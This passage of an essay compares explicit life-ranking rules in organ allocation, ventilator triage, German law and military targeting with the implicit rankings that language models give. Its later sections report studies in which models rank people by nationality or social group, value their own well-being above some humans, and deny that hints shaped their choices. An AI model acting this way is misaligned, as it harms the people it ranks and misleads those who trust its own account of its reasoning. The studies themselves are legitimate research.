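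The strongest reason to consult the public is that the public will bear the risk. Pedestrians had no representative of their own on Germany's Ethics Commission. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, regrets that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the commission's experts disagreed. Awad and colleagues warn that people who reject the rules may refuse to use the cars, and that a government that gives children no priority should expect a severe backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

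A backlash is a good reason to explain a rule, but not always a reason to change it. If carmakers followed local opinion about status, they would protect poor people least in the most unequal countries. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* therefore proposes that public attitudes should shape policy only if they are widely held, have survived rigorous screening for bias, and have strong support from several ethical theories. The preferences for sparing people of high status and people without disabilities would fail at once. The preference for sparing children might pass, though the theories that support it differ on the age at which that priority should end.

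Surveys can more safely guide the choice between rules that wrong nobody. A car that ignores personal features can stay on course, choose at random or alternate, and philosophers have no decisive argument for any of these. Participants in the 2025 study by Paulo and colleagues accepted the impartial option most often when it meant staying on course (76%), followed by choosing at random (67%) and alternating (61%). *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes another survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that produced the best result. A regulator could adopt that default because the public prefers it, and no pedestrian could complain that the choice depended on who she was.

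## How do medicine and the law of war use explicit rankings?

Hospitals and armies already follow written rules about whose life comes first. Some medical rules openly favour the young, though German and EU law forbid carmakers from doing the same when lives are at risk. Some military rules set how many civilian deaths a commander may risk without asking a superior.

### The American lung score

In 2024, American hospitals added 3,710 people to the lung transplant waiting list but transplanted only 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. Nearly 1,000 patients were still waiting. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the medically suitable candidates by a score from 0 to 100. The top candidate gets the first offer, and if the hospital declines it on the patient's behalf, the offer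 goes to the next.

HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, published by the US federal health agency that oversees transplants, explains the calculation. Each candidate gets a rating *R* between 0 and 1 on eight attributes, and each attribute has a weight *W*:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} W_k R_k$$

Medical urgency and expected survival after the transplant can each earn up to 23.61 points. Joining the list before the age of 18 earns 18.89, and being close to the donor's hospital earns up to 15. Blood type, antibodies, height and having once donated an organ can each earn up to 4.72. The urgency rating depends on *d*, the number of days the patient would probably live during the next year without a transplant:

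$$R = \frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}$$

Patients gain points fastest when they are expected to die soon. A drop in expected survival from 300 days to 200 adds about 2.5 points, while a drop from 100 days to 10 adds about 12.

Two of HRSA's worked examples are a ten-year-old child and a 69-year-old who once donated an organ:

| Source of points | Aged 10 | Aged 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1.80 | 3.23 |
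| Expected survival after transplant | 17.60 | 16.42 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 6.22 | 3.42 |
| Joined the list before 18 | 18.89 | 0 |
| Once donated an organ | 0 | 4.72 |
| Distance | 14.76 | 12.89 |
| **Total** | **59.27** | **40.69** |

HRSA doesn't present the two candidates as rivals, and lungs that fit one would hardly fit the other. But without the points for youth, the child would score 40.38 and rank just below the older candidate. Those points are a direct preference for the young, because other parts of the score already cover the child's medical prospects. Age also affects the survival predictions for candidates aged 12 and over. In the waiting-list prediction, being older helps a candidate because it raises their predicted risk of dying soon, and so their urgency.

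The points for blood type and height use personal traits for a different purpose, which is to partly make up for a patient's disadvantage in finding a compatible donor. For example, a patient with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors, while a patient with type AB can accept lungs from donors of any blood type. The nearest equivalent on the road is a self-driving car that leaves cyclists a wider gap because a crash would hurt them more.

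The weight on distance shows how practical needs compete with medical ones. A patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor's hospital gets 9 points fewer than one 400 miles away. A patient expected to live 70 days gets roughly 9 points more for urgency than one expected to live 200. Anyone can work out this trade-off from the published formula, but a pedestrian can't do the same for a robotaxi's planner.

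The board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the policy, raised this weight from 10 to 15 points in an emergency decision in November 2025. The other weights fell by about 6% to make room, so the bonus for children dropped from 20 points to 18.89. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that since the score came into use in 2023, more and more lungs had gone to patients out of ranked order. The board hoped that shorter journeys would make the order easier to follow. The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it following public comment, and the network plans to track deaths and transplants by age group, blood type, height and urgency.

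Early results seem good. RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, reports that patients in the top 5% for urgency were about a third as likely to die on the waiting list as such patients were under the system used before 2017. Medical care also changed over those years, so the score may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### Who gets a ventilator?

A lung score ranks patients who are all still waiting for an organ. Intensive-care triage must also deal with patients who are already using a scarce ventilator. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) describes New York State's 2015 pandemic guidelines in detail. The guidelines have three steps.

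Doctors first exclude patients whose conditions would kill them almost immediately even with aggressive treatment. They then calculate a SOFA score from 0 to 24, which measures how badly six organ systems are failing. Higher scores mean a greater risk of death. A triage officer or committee, who never meets the patient, uses the score to assign a colour code. Red patients get ventilators first, yellow patients come next, and blue patients get other care. Patients on ventilators have a trial period, with assessments after 48 and 120 hours and every 48 hours after that.

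Suppose a man arrives with a score of 9, which puts him in the yellow category. A ventilator is free and no red patient needs it, so he gets it. If his score has fallen to 5 after two days, he moves to red and keeps the ventilator, even if a woman with a score of 3 has just arrived. If it has risen to 13, he moves to blue, and staff take him off the ventilator and offer him other treatment or palliative care.

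The guidelines forbid triage officers to compare patients with each other, because doing so may introduce prejudice. Officers instead compare each patient's score with fixed cut-offs and with that patient's earlier scores. This is still a ranking, since patients in the red group come before those in the yellow group, but it ignores small differences within a group. When medical evidence can't distinguish between candidates, the hospital draws lots. Old age doesn't count against anyone, although youth can break a tie when children are among the candidates. Health workers get no priority.

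The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) excludes nobody and gives each patient a score from 1 to 8, with lower scores getting higher priority. The score depends on the chance of leaving hospital alive and on whether the patient would probably die within a year anyway. Beyond that year, life expectancy doesn't matter, so someone likely to live 3 more years ranks equally with someone likely to live 30. Frontline essential workers, including bus drivers and grocery clerks, get higher priority because they accepted a greater risk of infection for everyone's sake. Age breaks ties between patients with similar scores, so a 45-year-old would come before an 85-year-old.

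Pittsburgh's planners also wanted to correct a bias in the medical scores. They cite evidence that SOFA overestimates the risk of death for Black patients compared with white ones. If a Black patient and a white patient both have a 70% chance of survival, but the score puts the Black patient's chance at 60%, the white patient gets the bed, even though the formula doesn't include race. The planners therefore prefer another score, LAPS2, and suggest an adjustment for people from the most deprived neighbourhoods.

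New York's ban on considering race or social status prevents doctors from deliberately favouring white patients, but it doesn't correct the implicit ranking that a biased score creates. Pittsburgh's correction at least addresses that ranking, though crudely. It depends on where patients live, so it misses poor people on rich streets and also helps rich people on poor ones.

Hospitals have seldom had to apply such rules. *How common SOFA and ventilator time trial criteria would have performed during the COVID-19 pandemic* mentions only one documented case of ventilator rationing under New York's exclusion criteria during New York City's first surge. However, Alaska and Idaho later activated standards that allowed ventilator rationing.

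### What the German court allowed

Germany had no law on intensive-care triage when the pandemic began, only recommendations from medical associations. Several people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that doctors might treat their impairments as signs of a poor prognosis. In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the court ruled that the legislature had failed to protect them and ordered it to act as soon as possible.

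The judges accepted one criterion for ranking patients, the chance of surviving the acute illness with intensive care. They thought this did not involve judging what a life is worth. They rejected long-term survival because it would regularly rank people last if a disability shortened their lives, or if doctors only assumed that it did. Suppose a disabled patient has an 80% chance of surviving the illness and would then live about 5 years, while another patient has a 60% chance and would live about 40. The disabled patient comes first if doctors rank by short-term survival, but the other patient comes first if they rank by expected years of life, which are about 4 for the disabled patient and 24 for the other.

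The court also worried about frailty scales. These can help doctors decide quickly and consistently, but they may rate people as frail for needing help with everyday tasks, even if that need has little to do with surviving pneumonia.

The passage on human dignity matters most for harm-ranking policies in general. The judges cited their 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft and repeated that dignity "prohibits any weighing of life against life", but held that the legislature may still define criteria for allocating scarce treatment. So the aircraft judgment allows at least some written rules about whom to rescue, despite its ban on weighing lives. Germany's Ethics Commission failed to settle a similar distinction for cars.

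Germany's parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) summarises. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and could not count disability, age or frailty against anyone. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law also banned taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another, known as *ex-post triage*.

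Doctors challenged the law, and the court declared it void in a decision published on 4 November 2025, with two of the eight judges dissenting. The court held that the law interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass such a rule. It therefore didn't rule on whether banning ex-post triage is right. When the court struck down the aircraft provision in 2006, it also found that parliament lacked the power to pass it, but it condemned the provision's substance too.

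The 2021 duty to protect disabled people remains, and the German states can now pass their own rules. The Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025) welcomed the ruling on behalf of the city's doctors. Two days later, *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), a statement by the federal and state commissioners for disabled people, urged the states to agree on uniform protection. The states had not done so by April 2026, when the Deutscher Behindertenrat's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* repeated the demand. Germany thus banned driverless cars from weighing personal traits but had no comparable law for intensive care.

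The disability council wants to go further than the court required. If several patients all have a real chance of surviving with treatment, it thinks doctors should not compare those chances. Doctors would then have to choose by arrival order or luck. If one patient has an 80% chance and another has a 60% chance, tossing a coin would save about one fewer life in every ten such pairs than always treating the patient with the better chance, but it would remove a judgement where prejudice could enter.

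| | New York, 2015 | Pittsburgh, 2021 | Germany, 2022 (now void) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main criterion | Short-term survival | Survival to discharge and for the following year | Short-term survival |
| Old age | Does not count | Breaks ties | Forbidden |
| Essential work | No priority | Priority | No priority |
| Deprived neighbourhood | Does not count | May improve the score | Does not count |
| Taking a ventilator away | Allowed after a trial | Allowed after serious decline | Forbidden if done for another patient |

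### Taking a ventilator away

Most arguments for medical rankings assume that the patients ranked lowest simply don't get help, which is harder to maintain when a doctor switches off a ventilator that is keeping someone alive. Under New York's guidelines, a yellow (intermediate-priority) patient whose condition is poor but stable can lose a ventilator if no blue (lowest-priority) patient is using one. A patient who might have recovered then dies because a doctor removed the ventilator.

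To save one patient, a doctor might stop a treatment that another still needs. German lawyers have often treated this as killing. In March 2020, the German Ethics Council, which advises the government, said that it is not objectively lawful, though a doctor who does it in an emergency might expect leniency. German law takes much the same view of a driver who kills one person to save several.

A ban on ex-post triage also has drawbacks. It favours whoever arrives first, including people who live near a hospital or recognise the symptoms early, and it may make doctors reluctant to start treating a patient with uncertain prospects, because they couldn't later move the ventilator to someone else. And unlike a pedestrian in a car's path, the patient depends on a shared machine to survive. For these reasons, ending a trial of ventilation that the hospital explained in advance seems closer to withholding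 help than to running someone over.

That judgement would change if the ventilator were the patient's own. Some people with chronic conditions depend on a ventilator for years, and taking it to save a stranger would be much more like an attack. New York's guidelines protect these patients while they stay in a long-term care facility, but an acute-care hospital treats them like everyone else who needs a ventilator. Han and Koch acknowledge that this may deter them from going to hospital. So withdrawal is acceptable more because the patient has a weaker claim to a shared machine than because the doctor "only" stops treatment.

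### Software that ranks patients

The New York and Pittsburgh protocols leave the final decision to people, but researchers have also studied how language models handle triage. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. The study repeated each case with different descriptions of the patient's race, income, housing, gender or sexuality but the same medical details, and collected about 1.7 million answers.

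The models gave different advice depending on how patients were described. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as rich, and often suggested basic tests or none for poorer patients. They more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors would consider necessary. Extra care isn't always better, so these results don't amount to a single ranking from favoured to neglected. Patients in these cases also weren't competing for one bed. But a hospital that used such a model for triage could end up ranking patients by social group, which its written protocol forbids.

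In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, instead makes the decision-maker's values adjustable. It began in 2022 and focuses on emergencies where trusted experts disagree, especially battlefield triage and mass-casualty disasters. Its researchers try to measure the attributes that guide a human expert's choices, build software that matches them, and learn whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to software that decides as they would.

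Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and "moral desert", or whether patients deserve less help because of what they did. They instructed open language models to give each attribute more or less importance. A medic could therefore have the same model give less help to the person who caused an explosion or ignore blame, without retraining it.

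That flexibility is useful for studying disagreement among experts, but some of the settings would be illegal in war. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention forbids medics to discriminate among the wounded by sex, race, nationality, religion or politics. Only urgent medical reasons may decide who gets treatment first, and the rule covers wounded enemies too. An army that set its triage software to rank enemy soldiers last because they had started the fight would break the rule, even if its own medics agreed with the ranking.

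### Civilians and military advantage

The law of war is far more permissive about attacks than about medical treatment. For attacks, it ranks people mainly by status. Soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters but may never deliberately attack civilians. Under the rule of *proportionality*, in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I (1977), an attack is also unlawful if the harm expected to civilians as a side effect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but accept proportionality as customary law.

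Proportionality resembles the last condition of double effect and is equally vague. The treaty sets no ratio for weighing civilian lives against a military gain such as a destroyed radar station. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike can be unlawful even if it kills nobody, or lawful even if it kills many.

Article 57 is more precise about numbers. If a commander can gain a similar advantage by attacking any of several targets, he must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Suppose destroying either a bridge or a depot would stop the same supply convoy, and he expects two civilian deaths at the bridge and eight at the depot. He must attack the bridge, if he attacks at all. More than 170 states have joined the treaty that contains this rule.

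Armies use a set procedure to estimate civilian harm. The US military's method, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in an instruction in 2009, has five levels. Analysts first confirm the target and look for civilians and protected buildings nearby. If the weapon's effects might reach them, the analysts consider a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of attack. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level, using tables of how many people are usually in each type of building at each time of day. In an invented example, a bomb would affect 1,000 square metres of flats, which hold three people per 100 square metres at night. If it would injure or kill half of those people, the estimate is 15.

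Commanders can compare this estimate with a preset limit, the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*. Marc Garlasco, who had selected targets for the Pentagon, told CBS in 2007 that during the invasion of Iraq a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. A strike below the limit could still be disproportionate, since even five deaths would be excessive if the target were trivial.

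Because this kind of limit applies to each strike separately, ten strikes expected to kill 29 civilians each, or 290 in total, could go ahead without top-level approval, while a single strike expected to kill 30 would need it. Officers under pressure may also come to treat any number of deaths below the limit as acceptable.

### The dispute over targeting in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* on allegations from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system used in Israel's war in Gaza. They said it rated people from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and at one point had marked up to 37,000 as suspects. They also said staff sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. Two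 of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For some senior commanders, the reported figure was over 100.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It called the system a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it assesses every strike individually and does not carry out attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

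In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported from its own investigation that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on a much wider range of targets than before, with up to 20 civilians endangered in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said its forces had followed the law.

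On either newspaper's account, commanders, not software, set the limit of 20. If the allegations are accurate, software affected the result mainly by supplying targets faster. A limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike allows up to 200 if analysts find ten targets and up to 2,000 if a machine helps them find a hundred. A per-strike limit that once seemed cautious can therefore become very permissive without anyone changing it.

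Such a limit can also conceal a ranking by nationality. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer argued in 2009 that an army should take as much care with enemy civilians as it would with its own citizens. A commander could test a limit of 20 by asking whether he would keep it if the people in the building were his compatriots. If he would lower it, the limit gives foreign civilians less protection because of their nationality.

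### How much of this applies to cars?

A fair way to distribute organs may be an unfair way to distribute injuries, because the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. If a 69-year-old ranks below a child on the lung transplant list and doesn't get the lungs, he dies of lung disease, having missed a chance at something neither of them owned. A car that swerved into a 69-year-old pedestrian to spare a child would injure someone who would otherwise have been safe.

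This argument is weaker if both people will die unless the car turns, as in Patrick Lin's case of the girl and the grandmother. Steering away from the girl then saves one of two people already in danger, much as giving her a donor organ would. The difference between harming and helping therefore can't justify a ban on considering age in every crash. In a case like Lin's, the ban needs another justification, such as the risk of demeaning old people or the car's limited ability to recognise who is in front of it.

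A better reason for treating cars differently is that there is no time to correct their mistakes. A transplant hospital can ask a review board for an exception if the score misrepresents its patient, and a triage officer can reassess a patient after two days. If a car's camera mistakes a short adult for a child, nobody can correct it before the car acts. This favours crude criteria that a car is unlikely to get wrong, and it counts heavily against anything like the eight-part lung score. People on the lung list, unlike pedestrians, also chose to join a queue, and they need some order of priority to get a transplant.

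Regulators could still copy how OPTN manages its score, and its practices would be just as useful for a machine that can hurt people as for a system that distributes organs. A carmaker could publish its weights, report injuries separately for each group of road users, and let a change expire unless a public review supports it.

Military practice is a much weaker precedent. A commander who expects excessive civilian deaths can call off the attack, and Article 57 requires him to. Unless holding fire would itself cost lives, he can avoid doing harm, which a car that can't stop in time cannot. He may also accept civilian deaths to gain a military advantage, but no car journey has a purpose that could justify accepting deaths.

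The law of war requires attackers choosing between equally useful targets to pick the one that endangers civilians least. This duty has a peacetime equivalent. If a robotaxi can reach its destination equally fast by two streets, and one passes a school as the children are leaving, its operator can send it down the other.

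## How do language models rank people, and what do their developers tell them?

A language model has no explicit formula for ranking people, but if researchers ask it often enough whom to save, its answers form a ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of one nationality or another from terminal illness. They used some of the answers to fit a ranking for each model, then tested it on the rest. The rankings predicted 93.4% of the held-back choices about nationalities and 98.6% of those about religions, where guessing would get about half right.

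These rankings are implicit. A model's "preference" here is only a pattern in its answers, which doesn't require that the model wants anything.

### From answers to an exchange rate

The usual method is a *random-utility model*, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assigns each outcome *i* an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for answers that vary from one occasion to the next. The probability that the model picks outcome *i* over outcome *j* is:

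$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a gap of zero into 50% and a large positive gap into nearly 100%. Software then searches for the values of μ and σ that make the recorded answers most likely.

To compare groups of people, researchers vary how many each option would save. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, the study that much of the later work tests or extends, fitted a curve for each group *X*:

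$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

Here *N* is the number of lives, *b* is the utility of saving one person, and *a* controls how fast utility grows with *N*. The *exchange rate* is how many lives in one group have the same utility as a given number in another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 0.5 for people from Arden and 1.2 for people from Boria, and that *a* is 1 for both. One Borian life then has a utility of 1.2, about the same as two Ardenite lives, since ln(2) + 0.5 ≈ 1.2. If every σ is 1, the model saves one Borian over one Ardenite 69% of the time.

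The same 69% preference can produce very different exchange rates:

| Value of *a* for both groups | Chance of saving one Borian over one Ardenite | Ardenite lives equal to one Borian life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 69% | about 1,100 |

In the last row, the model's answers hardly depend on the number of people, so it takes an enormous number of Ardenites to offset a modest gap between the groups. An extreme exchange rate can come from a strong bias between groups or from weak sensitivity to numbers, and a reader can't tell which without also knowing *a*.

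### Whose lives come out ahead

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from about 500 outcomes. Larger models gave more coherent answers, and models from different companies tended to converge. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It might deny preferring any country's people if asked outright. The study also found that models valued their own well-being above that of some humans.

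In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their 50 outcomes included averting one death and adding one year of life in each of seven world regions. They gave each model every pair of outcomes 20 times, in both orders, and asked each question in five settings. In four settings, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In the fifth, it got only the question, as in earlier research.

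The broad order hardly changed with what the model was writing, and saving a life always ranked above receiving money. The order among human lives was much less stable for some models. The correlation between any two settings was at least 0.96 for Claude, but it fell as low as 0.42 for Alibaba's Qwen. Even high correlations may overstate how stable the order of regions was, because a model that always ranked averting a death above adding a year of life, but ordered the regions at random, would still average about 0.75.

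Claude's answers about itself changed more between settings. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing "AI self-modification" above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings. Researchers would not have seen this if they had asked only the bare question.

Exchange rates also varied across the five settings. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them as the ratio of two utilities, setting the utility of "no change" at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Between human lives and receiving $1 million, the rate varied by a factor of 1.84. The ratio becomes huge when the second utility is close to zero, so their most extreme results, such as shifts of more than 150-fold for one model, are probably unreliable. The medians are more believable, and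 they are large enough to make any single published exchange rate doubtful.

A model's biases can also change direction with the question, so how favourably it describes a country is evidently a poor guide to how it ranks the people who live there. Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favoured richer and more Western places in millions of comparisons. The larger GPT-4o, however, valued American lives below Pakistani ones. When Trhlik and colleagues re-examined the work of Kerche and colleagues with new tests, three of the five models leaned towards poorer countries on questions such as which has "cooler people".

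Other researchers use trolley problems to measure how closely models match people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models come closer to the human answers from the Moral Machine. The relationship follows a power law, so each doubling of a model's size reduces the distance from those answers by the same proportion. The pattern held after allowing for model family and reasoning ability. Jin and colleagues compared models with human preferences on age, sex, status and numbers, using trolley problems in many languages. Such tests are useful for describing models, but a closer match to people doesn't make a model fairer. The Moral Machine answers, for example, favoured people of high status, so a model could come closer to them by discriminating more.

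### How easily the answers change

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested how much a short hint can change whom a model saves. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which of two groups of up to ten people to save. The groups differed by sex, age, wealth, nationality (American or Nigerian) or handedness. They asked each question without a hint, with a hint favouring one group, and with an equivalent hint favouring the other. In a typical hint, the user mentioned which group they would prefer to save.

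On average, the hints changed how often models chose a group by 15 percentage points, while rerunning the same questions changed it by about one point. Some hints backfired. For example, when DeepSeek V3.2 had to save either five young people or six old people, it normally saved the old because they were the larger group. It saved the young in five of eight trials when a hint favoured them, but in six of eight when a hint favoured the old.

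This makes a model's apparent neutrality hard to trust. In 44% of the cases where a model showed no detectable preference without a hint, there was still a significant difference in how strongly it responded to the two opposite hints. A hospital could test such a model with plain questions, find no bias between rich and poor patients, and still get biased answers once doctors added comments about their patients.

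Asking the model for an explanation doesn't solve the problem. When hints had significantly backfired, models in 78% of trials correctly identified the hint but denied that it had affected their choice. GPT-4o is similarly wrong about its own behaviour when it denies ranking nationalities.

In the rescue questions, letting models reason before answering reduced the effect of emotional appeals, role-play and the user's stated preference by 65% on average. But it more than tripled the effect of showing the model three earlier choices that favoured one group. DeepSeek, for instance, inferred from such examples that the task was to put rich people before poor ones. An organisation that gives a model its past decisions as a guide may therefore pass on any bias in them.

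When Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare countries, swapping the order of the two options also changed about a fifth of the answers. Rewording the questions mattered less. For one Llama model, paraphrases produced significant changes in 10% of tests, while changing the writing task did so in 37%. A ranking can therefore look much more stable than it is if researchers check it only by rewording the question.

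The answer options also affect the results, as they did for people who took the Moral Machine's dilemmas. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between values such as truthfulness and privacy, but also let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. The experiment compared values, not people, but it suggests that forcing models to choose between lives may also turn weak or missing preferences into a complete ranking.

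### Do the answers predict what a model does?

Mahajan and colleagues also compared the values that models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both sets of questions forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral on the abstract questions, which removed its weakest preferences. But when models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, many had correlations near zero or below. These low correlations are partly due to the method, because the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, which gave some models few choices to rank.

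Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for people they rank highly. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund an outcome, such as saving people of a certain nationality, if the model's work won a competition. Other models then judged pairs of texts without seeing the sponsor's promise.

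The text written for the outcome that the model ranked higher won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, because texts written after a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better writing than no prize.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that worrying preferences in forced-choice tests are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems right about the fear that a model might secretly pursue the interests of its favourite nationality. It is less reassuring when people ask a model to choose. If a hospital uses a model to rank patients, a biased ranking harms the patients at the bottom whether or not the model would ever try to harm them.

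According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. To use invented numbers, if a million people a year asked a chatbot where to give £50, and its ranking moved 5% of them from one country's charities to another's, it would redirect £2.5 million a year without pursuing any goal of its own.

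None of these experiments gave a model control over anything that could injure people, so they can't show whether a model that ranks nationalities in a questionnaire would apply the same ranking while operating a vehicle or a weapon. The large effects of context are a reason not to assume either answer.

### What the developers write

The Model Spec is OpenAI's main public statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimisation as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account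 of foreseeable consequences. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. These aims don't determine how to compare a serious injury to one person with minor injuries to five.

The absolute limits are more specific. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) rules out using the company's models to facilitate genocide, terrorism, torture, persecution and other severe harms. It also rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion", the limit closest to a rule about fairness between groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found these limits unchanged. They forbid kinds of conduct, whoever the victims are. They would apply to a government that wanted a model to help persecute a minority, but not to an ambulance service that had to choose between two callers.

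The Spec strictly ranks instructions rather than people. OpenAI's fundamental rules, which it calls *root* rules, override instructions from the developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions override those of users. A hospital's software company could therefore tell a model to rank patients by their chance of survival, and the model should comply unless a higher rule forbids it. OpenAI defends this kind of deference in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, saying that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model that pursued it would need some view of how much each person's interests count, so this choice keeps at least one source of rankings out of the model. It also leaves much of the decision about how to rank people to whoever deploys the model.

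Under the October 2025 version, a model should "default to inaction" when two root rules conflict. In a conversation, that usually means not answering. But if a model controls equipment that is already moving, inaction endangers whoever is in the way, as braking in a straight line does in a car.

Mowshowitz notes that the new version describes root rules with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law, which he thinks is a mistake. The emphasis on law would at least matter if someone used such a model to steer a car in Germany, where the Road Traffic Act forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when lives are in danger. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for choices between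 victims, because nobody needs guidance in the easy cases.

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Yuval Shany describes it as a detailed document that ranks priorities, sets some hard constraints and distinguishes strong duties from weak ones (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). He notes that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear rules. Mowshowitz draws a similar contrast between Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue and OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action.

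Ranking instructions, priorities or duties is different from ranking victims, but a ranking of values can still lead a model to rank people. Mahajan and colleagues used a list of 16 values, including justice and protection, that other researchers had drawn from the two companies' documents. If a model must choose between saving a child and saving an adult, protection might favour the child, while justice might favour treating them equally. A company that told its model to put protection first could create a preference for children without mentioning age.

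Models also don't always follow what their developers write. OpenAI tested its models against the Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover everything in the document, including tone, so they don't measure how often a model treats people unequally. Some failures come from the documents themselves. Mahajan and colleagues describe research by Zhang and colleagues in which models trained on the same specification resolved conflicts between values differently, often because the specification was contradictory or ambiguous.

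### Written rules for robots

Researchers have also written constitutions for robots that language models control. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, produced theirs from science fiction. They asked a model to recall moments when a machine had to make a decision in 824 books, films and other works, and to suggest rules that would prevent the bad choices. This gave them more than 13,000 rules. To assemble a constitution from these, a model considered the rules one at a time, rejected those with ethical problems, replaced or dropped those that overlapped, and sorted the rest by importance.

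The model's judgements agreed with people's 95.8% of the time when its prompt included a constitution, up from 79.4% without one. When the prompt contained text meant to make the model behave badly, adding the constitution raised agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%. But the test had only 51 questions and used human answers as the standard only where people agreed. People often disagree about the cases that matter most for ranking victims, as surveys about age have shown.

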